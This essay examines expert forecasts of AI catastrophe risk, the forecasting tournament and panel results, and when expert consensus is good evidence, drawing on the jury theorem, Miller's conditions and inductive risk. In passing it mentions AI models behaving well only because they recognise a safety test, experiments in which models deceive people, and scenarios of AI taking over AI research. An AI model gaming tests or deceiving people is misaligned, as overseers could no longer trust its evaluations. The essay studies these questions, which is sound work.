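The limits apply more to probabilities than to policy. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying should prompt the same response as a 25 per cent chance.

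### How the forecasts have turned out

By 2025, the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. It published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. This table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

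| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters had expected the gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

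The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to the other subjects, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both overestimated progress in green technology, predicting, for example, that machines would remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did. Individual participants were no more accurate than a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports combining experts' judgements.

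Todd's October 2026 review covers a more recent 18-month period and reaches a similar result for AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that models would score only 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of the year, about a third of what they had reached by September.

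### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys experts regularly instead of relying on a single tournament. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, who answer monthly surveys alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The institute can question the same people again later, and in 2026 it repeated a question from the initial survey for the first time, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

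The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its first report, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. One question asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge the pace of AI progress, but the institute had reported the answers as probabilities. The two are easy to confuse because an answer of 25 per cent could come from someone certain that a quarter of the panel will call progress rapid, or from someone who sees a one-in-four chance that the whole panel will.

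In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about catastrophes in which AI kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates for two scenarios. In one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the other it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
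|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even the panel's rapid-progress figure for 2100 is below the 12 per cent that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming anything about progress. The most likely reason is that the institute recruited a different mix of experts. AI has advanced faster than most people expected since 2022, which would normally make the newer figure higher.

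Superforecasters gave a 70 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, more than the experts' 62 per cent and twice the public's 35 per cent. Like the Delphi study's top level of harm, this question combines very different events, and $100 billion in damage is a far higher threshold than 50 deaths. Their forecast still suggests that superforecasters think serious harm from AI is likely and mainly doubt that it will reach the scale of a global catastrophe.

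### Being right about progress and being right about catastrophe

The institute found practically no correlation between how accurate participants had been on the tournament's 38 questions and how high they put the risks for 2100. The results therefore do not support the conclusion that people who foresaw rapid AI progress are also right about its dangers. But they are only weak evidence that no connection exists, because most of the questions were not about AI.

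Accurate forecasts of AI progress matter for judging the risk, because most forecasters think faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose someone accepts the panel's estimates for 2100 and, for simplicity, considers only two scenarios: slow progress, with a 2 per cent risk, and rapid progress, with a 10 per cent risk. If they think rapid progress has a 20 per cent chance, their overall estimate is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 per cent. If they raise that chance to 60 per cent because of the record since 2022, their estimate rises to 6.8 per cent. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent under slow progress and 0.5 per cent under rapid progress would go from 0.18 to 0.34 per cent with the same change. Both estimates almost double, but the first is still about twenty times the second.

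Forecasters disagree about what very capable AI would do and how well people would respond, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about either. A forecaster who understands how computing power improves models can correctly predict their results on mathematics tests and still misjudge whether governments would shut down a dangerous system in time.

The catastrophe forecasts will be hard to score. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 99.99 per cent probability that the world would reach the end of 2030 without an AI catastrophe, and its AI experts gave 99.65 per cent. If no catastrophe happens, that outcome will have been only 1.003 times as likely on the superforecasters' view as on the experts', which gives almost no reason to trust one group over the other. Many more of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, but only a catastrophe would clearly separate the two groups.

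### What the authors of "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" agree on

Two widely read publications of April 2025 described almost opposite futures. "AI 2027" is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people within a few years. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI would change the world over decades, as electricity did, because companies and institutions adapt slowly. That November, Kapoor and Narayanan joined three of the scenario's authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, in a statement called "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology".

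They used the term "strong AGI" for, roughly, an AI that can do everything people can do with their minds. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if someone developed and deployed it in the near future. Their disagreement is therefore largely about whether and when strong AGI will arrive, and how quickly the world would change before then.

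They also agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that nobody knew how to make sure AI systems have the goals their developers intend, and that, for now, AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems. They supported transparency and audits of AI companies, and wanted governments to get better at tracking the industry. All five thought that a company secretly using AI to rapidly improve AI would be dangerous, and that governments should watch for it.

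This is more agreement on policy than one would expect from the gap between their forecasts, and they reached it without agreeing on a single probability. But five people who were willing to write together do not represent their camps, and general support for transparency does not settle how much the law should require companies to reveal. Kapoor and Narayanan have also argued for making society more resilient instead of restricting who can have powerful AI. That position is harder to hold for someone who expects superintelligence within a few years.

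The five also expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks soon, and the FrontierMath scores of 2026 support this. Both sides predicted it, so the result does not favour either. A better crux would be how much AI research speeds up once AI does most of the work, because "AI 2027" predicts a dramatic acceleration and Kapoor and Narayanan do not.

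## When agreement among experts is evidence

Kapoor, Narayanan and three people who wrote "AI 2027" expect very different futures, yet all five agree that nobody knows how to make sure AI systems have the goals their developers intend. Their agreement gives someone who cannot check this claim some reason to believe it. Agreement is strong evidence when people reach the same conclusion separately, but it may be worth little more than one opinion when they read the same papers and trust the same colleagues.

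### The jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet analysed majority votes on questions with two possible answers, one of them correct, such as whether a defendant is guilty. Suppose each judge is right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one does not make a mistake by another more likely. The majority of five judges is then right about 68 per cent of the time, and the majority of 101 judges about 98 per cent. On average about 61 of the 101 will be right, give or take five, so the number is unlikely to fall below 51. But if each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

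The result changes greatly if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. A common approximation for that smaller number is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With 101 judges and a correlation of 0.2, it gives roughly five. A majority of five independent judges is right about 68 per cent of the time, so the other 96 judges add almost nothing. Adding a thousand more would not help, because the equivalent number of independent judges can never exceed 1/*r*, which is five here.

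The formula is exact only for averages, but the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model of correlated votes, gives a very close figure of 67 per cent for the same 101 judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured such a correlation among nine AI models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right on 72 per cent of 1,000 items, no better than the best single model. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94 per cent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

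Human experts may be less alike than language models. But Kohli could calculate the correlation only because there was an answer key, and nobody has one for the long-term risks of AI. A group of 100 contributors to a report could therefore be equivalent to 50 independent judges or to only three.

### Why experts make the same mistakes

Secret ballots and anonymous questionnaires stop experts from copying one another, but they do not make the experts' errors independent. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021), votes also become correlated through common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts and methods. They give the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security video. Nearly every juror will get this case wrong, and a larger jury is even more likely to convict.

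Safety tests could mislead AI experts in the same way. Everyone who relies on a test result will be too optimistic if the model behaved well because it recognised the test, and too pessimistic if a contrived test provoked behaviour that would never occur in real use. Asking more experts who have seen the same result does not correct either error.

Influential people are another common cause. Suppose each expert would be right 60 per cent of the time on their own but sometimes follows a famous colleague. When the colleague is wrong, an expert can be right only by judging independently and correctly. If experts follow the colleague more than one time in six, their chance of being right when the colleague is wrong falls below half (five-sixths of 60 per cent is 50 per cent). A large group will then almost always be wrong whenever the colleague is wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann cite this result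 as one of several ways the theorem's optimistic conclusion fails.

Wilson and Farrow (2018), in *Combining Judgements from Correlated Experts*, write that shared backgrounds and experience also cause experts' judgements to correlate. Members of each group in the 2022 forecasting tournament had these in common, so neither the low estimates of the 88 superforecasters nor the higher estimates of the AI experts should be counted as independent pieces of evidence.

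*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) analyzed data from expert panels whose answers researchers could later check. It found that agreement among a panel's experts did not predict how well the panel performed, which is another reason for caution about treating agreement as evidence.

Discussion among experts makes their judgements more dependent on one another, but it also spreads evidence and exposes errors, so each judgement may become more reliable. Experts can keep a record of their separate views by writing down their estimates before the discussion, as the IPCC suggests to its authors.

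For the same reason, several assessments can be useful. An outsider learns more from two separate panels that reach the same conclusion than from one panel twice the size. Bommasani worries that parallel efforts to form a consensus would fragment the field, and he may be right if the purpose is to persuade researchers to adopt a common view.

The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether an AI system can copy itself to another computer. The question of whether a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe is acceptable may not have a correct answer. If it does not, a large majority shows what people value but is not evidence that they are right.

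### Miller's conditions

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that an outsider may infer that a claim is true from experts' agreement on it when knowledge is the best explanation of that agreement. The alternative explanations are that the experts were lucky, that something systematically misled them, or that they agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth. By consensus, Miller means very wide agreement that may leave a few dissenters.

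He illustrates the danger with stomach ulcers. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused them. A 1954 paper by a prominent scientist had seemed to refute the rival theory, which blamed bacteria. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies earned more from acid-reducing medicines, which patients had to keep taking, than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. These influences were largely separate, but they all favoured the same wrong answer. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to challenge the consensus.

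Miller proposes three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation for experts' agreement. The experts must share standards of evidence and basic assumptions, varied lines of evidence must appear to support the same conclusion, and those who agree must be socially diverse. Each condition can be met to varying degrees, and AI risk research meets them much better for some claims than for others.

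**Shared standards.** At the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo, delegates agreed on a text partly because terms such as "family planning" and "reproductive rights" could mean different things to different people. Miller does not think one can infer knowledge from this kind of agreement. Agreement on statements about AI catastrophes has the same weakness when some experts imagine mass deaths and others imagine $100 billion in losses. But experts do not need to share a whole worldview. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they use the same equations and accept the same experiments. People who consider AI a normal technology and people who expect superintelligence can likewise accept the same test of whether a model finds flaws in software, though they have no comparable test for whether people will lose control of AI.

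Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when it rests on different kinds of evidence that are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. The case for human-caused warming, for example, rests on physics, temperature records and evidence from past climates. Evidence on AI-assisted hacking also comes from several sources, including competitions, laboratory tests and real attacks. For loss of control, researchers have mathematical arguments about idealised agents, experiments in which models deceive people, and the 2026 Hugging Face incident. These different methods give some support to the claim that current training can produce unwanted behaviour. They give much less support to a particular probability of catastrophe, because each requires a further assumption about how far the behaviour will carry over to more capable systems. Miller also requires that experts not ignore contrary evidence,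 such as the finding in the 2024 International AI Safety Report that some newer models were easier to control than older ones.

**Social diversity.** Miller imagines a consensus, supported by several kinds of study, that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. If tobacco companies turned out to have funded all the studies, the agreement would lose most of its value as evidence, even if nobody could find a flaw in any of them. AI companies produce much of the evidence on AI risk, and some assessors have financial interests in AI. The Delphi study's experts were mainly in North America and Europe, and some of the best-known sceptics did not attend the Singapore meetings.

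Jacob Stegenga disputes the last condition, as Miller reports in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*. Stegenga thinks that assessing all the evidence by rigorous methods would be enough, and that too much diversity can make it harder to limit how freely people interpret it. This would be a good argument in a field with well-established methods, but AI risk research has no agreed system for grading evidence, so for now a varied group is one of the few protections against a shared bias.

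The claim that nobody knows how to give AI systems the intended goals meets these standards fairly well. People with opposite forecasts accept it, and neither group needs it to be true to defend its forecast. But the ulcer case shows that people can also agree on something false for separate reasons. A campaigner might stress this gap in knowledge to win support for regulation, and a researcher might stress it to get funding.

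### The case against a single voice

Experts may also hide their disagreements on purpose. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published a report by leading geneticists on the biological effects of atomic radiation. John Beatty, a philosopher of biology, found that the report masked major disagreements about how much radiation was safe. According to Miller, the geneticists feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over radiation safety, and they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty. Readers could learn little about the safe dose from the joint statement, because the geneticists had reasons to issue it whatever the evidence showed.

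The philosopher Miriam Solomon argues that a science is often better off with dissent than with consensus. If two theories each explain something the other cannot, researchers should divide their effort between them, roughly in proportion to each theory's empirical success. Consensus is justified only when one theory has all the empirical success, which is rare. If every researcher blamed the Hugging Face incident on poor security, for example, nobody would look for evidence that the agents' training also contributed.

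Solomon is also sceptical of meetings meant to produce a consensus. She studied a long-running US National Institutes of Health programme in which panels issued statements on medical questions. She concluded that a meeting could help only after there was enough evidence to support a statement and before the evidence was so clear that doctors did not need one. The institutes usually held their meetings outside that period.

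Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, argues against reducing expert advice to a single answer. In "Keep it complex", published in *Nature* in 2010, he pointed to dozens of studies of the health and environmental risks of energy technologies. Many gave narrow ranges, but the ranges differed so much between studies that the literature as a whole supported no clear ranking of the technologies. An adviser who picks one study, or averages them, hides that the answer depends on the assumptions. Stirling wants "plural and conditional" advice, which sets out several defensible conclusions and the assumptions that lead to each. For AI, an adviser might write that the risk is small if progress slows before systems can work unsupervised for months, and much larger if it doesn't slow by then and developers find no better safeguards. A minister would find this more useful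 than an average of the two estimates.

Daniel Sarewitz, an American scholar of science policy, doubts that better advice can end some disputes. In "How science makes environmental controversies worse" (2004), he argued that nature is so complex, and scientific disciplines so varied, that each side in a dispute about values can find sound research to support it, and more studies give both sides more material. He thought people should first argue openly about their values, then use science to pursue the goals they had chosen. His account fits the argument over genetically modified crops fairly well but fits AI less well, because many participants in the AI debate would support different policies if they learned that a catastrophe was a hundred times more or less likely than they had thought.

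### What a summary is for

Decision-makers nevertheless need someone to summarise the research. A minister with a day to decide on a bill cannot read thousands of papers, and if scientists do not provide a summary, lobbyists will. Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel add, in reply to Solomon, that panels answer questions that ordinary research does not address. A laboratory may publish how often a model deceives its testers, but a government wants to know whether the test is reliable enough to use in a law. A panel can also explain its reasoning, unlike a collection of studies.

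A second reply is that opponents of regulation exploit published doubts. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway showed how a small group of scientists with political and industry connections disputed the evidence on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. An internal tobacco company memo from 1969 summed up the strategy in the words "Doubt is our product". One of the scientists, Frederick Seitz, oversaw a research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds before he attacked the IPCC's 1995 report. No study can remove every doubt, so people who profit from delay can always ask for another study.

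Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner have proposed a test for harmful dissent that, according to Miller, has four conditions: wrongly rejecting the claim would have severe consequences, the dissenting research violates established standards, it protects producers from risk at the public's expense, and the two kinds of risk fall on different people. A company-funded paper that used poor methods to deny a danger from AI could meet most of these conditions. The second is hard to apply because AI researchers have few established standards to violate. Anyone who used the test today would have to rely on their own view of what good evidence is, which is often what the dispute is about.

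Hiding dissent is a risky defence against people like Seitz, since an opponent who discovers a suppressed objection can use it to discredit the whole report. Reporting how many experts disagree is safer, because readers can then see whether the dissenters are a small minority. Oreskes counted dissent in this way when she classified abstracts of papers on global climate change and found none that rejected human influence.

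Beatty and Alfred Moore suggest another compromise, in which members of a group may disagree about the claim as long as they agree that they debated it adequately and that the text may stand as the group's position. The UN panel's statement that no member need endorse every point comes close to this, though outsiders cannot learn from it how the panel ran the debate.

### How much evidence is enough

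Even a panel that hides nothing must decide when the evidence is strong enough to state a conclusion. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this decision depends on values. A scientist should demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill someone. Philosophers call the chance of such mistakes and their consequences inductive risk.

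Suppose two experts agree that there is a 20 per cent chance that a new AI model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, and each has to decide whether to issue a warning. If the first expert thinks a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, she will issue a warning whenever the probability exceeds 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. If the second thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, he will issue one only when it exceeds 50 per cent. The first will therefore issue a warning and the second will not, even though they agree on the probability.

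Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists should only report probabilities and leave the decision to others. The IPCC's calibrated language largely follows this advice. Reporting probabilities does not remove the problem, because scientists still have to decide when the evidence is good enough to state one. Heather Douglas later showed that such decisions begin much earlier. Pathologists examining slides of rat livers to find out whether dioxin caused cancer had to classify borderline cases. Counting them as tumours made regulators more likely to restrict a harmless dose and less likely to allow a harmful one. A researcher deciding whether a model's evasive answer counts as deception faces the same kind of choice.

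Panels make similar choices when they word their findings. "There is no strong evidence that the model helps amateurs" and "tests cannot rule out that the model helps amateurs" can both be true of the same results. The first wording suits a reader who mainly wants to avoid false alarms, and the second suits one who fears missing a danger. A panel that wants to be neutral can include both statements and explain what further evidence would change them.

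Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence a person demands, but not to count as evidence. A panel chair who fears a catastrophe may ask for very strong proof before writing that a system is safe, but that fear is no reason to write that the system is dangerous. The IPCC makes a similar distinction when it lets authors report low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern. The size of the possible harm can justify including a finding, but it does not raise the confidence assigned to it.

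### Comparing models instead of opinions

Some researchers would rather compare models of how harm comes about than count opinions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts. A risk model, as the paper defines it, breaks the path from an AI capability to a harm into steps, such as an attacker choosing a target, getting into its network and causing damage, and gives each step a probability. The participants largely agreed that the field needs several such models. Similar results from models with different assumptions should increase confidence in those results. When results differ, researchers can look for the assumption responsible, which is harder with two experts' overall impressions.

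The models may also agree on which measure works best when they disagree about the size of the risk. These are invented estimates of the yearly damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks:

| Invented model | No new measures | With measure A | With measure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Second | $10 billion | $5 billion | $9 billion |
| Third | $100 billion | $30 billion | $60 billion |

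If both measures cost the same, a government can choose A over B without knowing which model is right. But it can't tell from the ranking alone whether A is worth taking at all. If A costs $2 billion a year, it is a waste of money according to the first model and a bargain according to the other two.

Different models may not be independent. They may use the same benchmarks, the same incident reports and estimates from the same few experts. They may also leave out the same scenarios, as the ice-sheet models behind the IPCC's 2007 range left out the same process. Jackson and colleagues note that because models cover only some of the ways harm could happen, participants thought many current methods may in effect give lower bounds. If so, averaging their results would not produce a central estimate.

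Most current risk models treat the steps of an attack as independent. If an attack has three steps and an AI system has a 50 per cent chance of managing each, the whole attack would then succeed 12.5 per cent of the time. But a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. If one skill decided all three steps, the attack would succeed 50 per cent of the time. A risk model with ten uncertain quantities has 45 pairs that might be related in this way, and researchers seldom have the data to estimate those relationships. If all the models make the same simplification, they can agree closely and still be wrong, by a factor of four in this example.

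Because experts are scarce and expensive, some teams use language models to simulate them and estimate the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, since the systems estimating the risk are of the same kind as those that may cause it. Kohli found that nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones on questions with known answers, so a large panel of simulated experts may provide very little independent information on questions whose answers are unknown.

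Weather forecasters also combine models, and give more weight to those that have predicted well. They can do this because they find out the next day whether it rained. AI risk modellers have no catastrophes to check their estimates against, but they can check individual steps in their models. For example, researchers can run a randomised trial in which only some novices have access to an AI model, and compare how often each group completes a hacking task. If several teams publish their predictions before such trials, researchers can use the results to see how accurate each risk model was on that step and whether the risk models tend to be wrong in the same direction.
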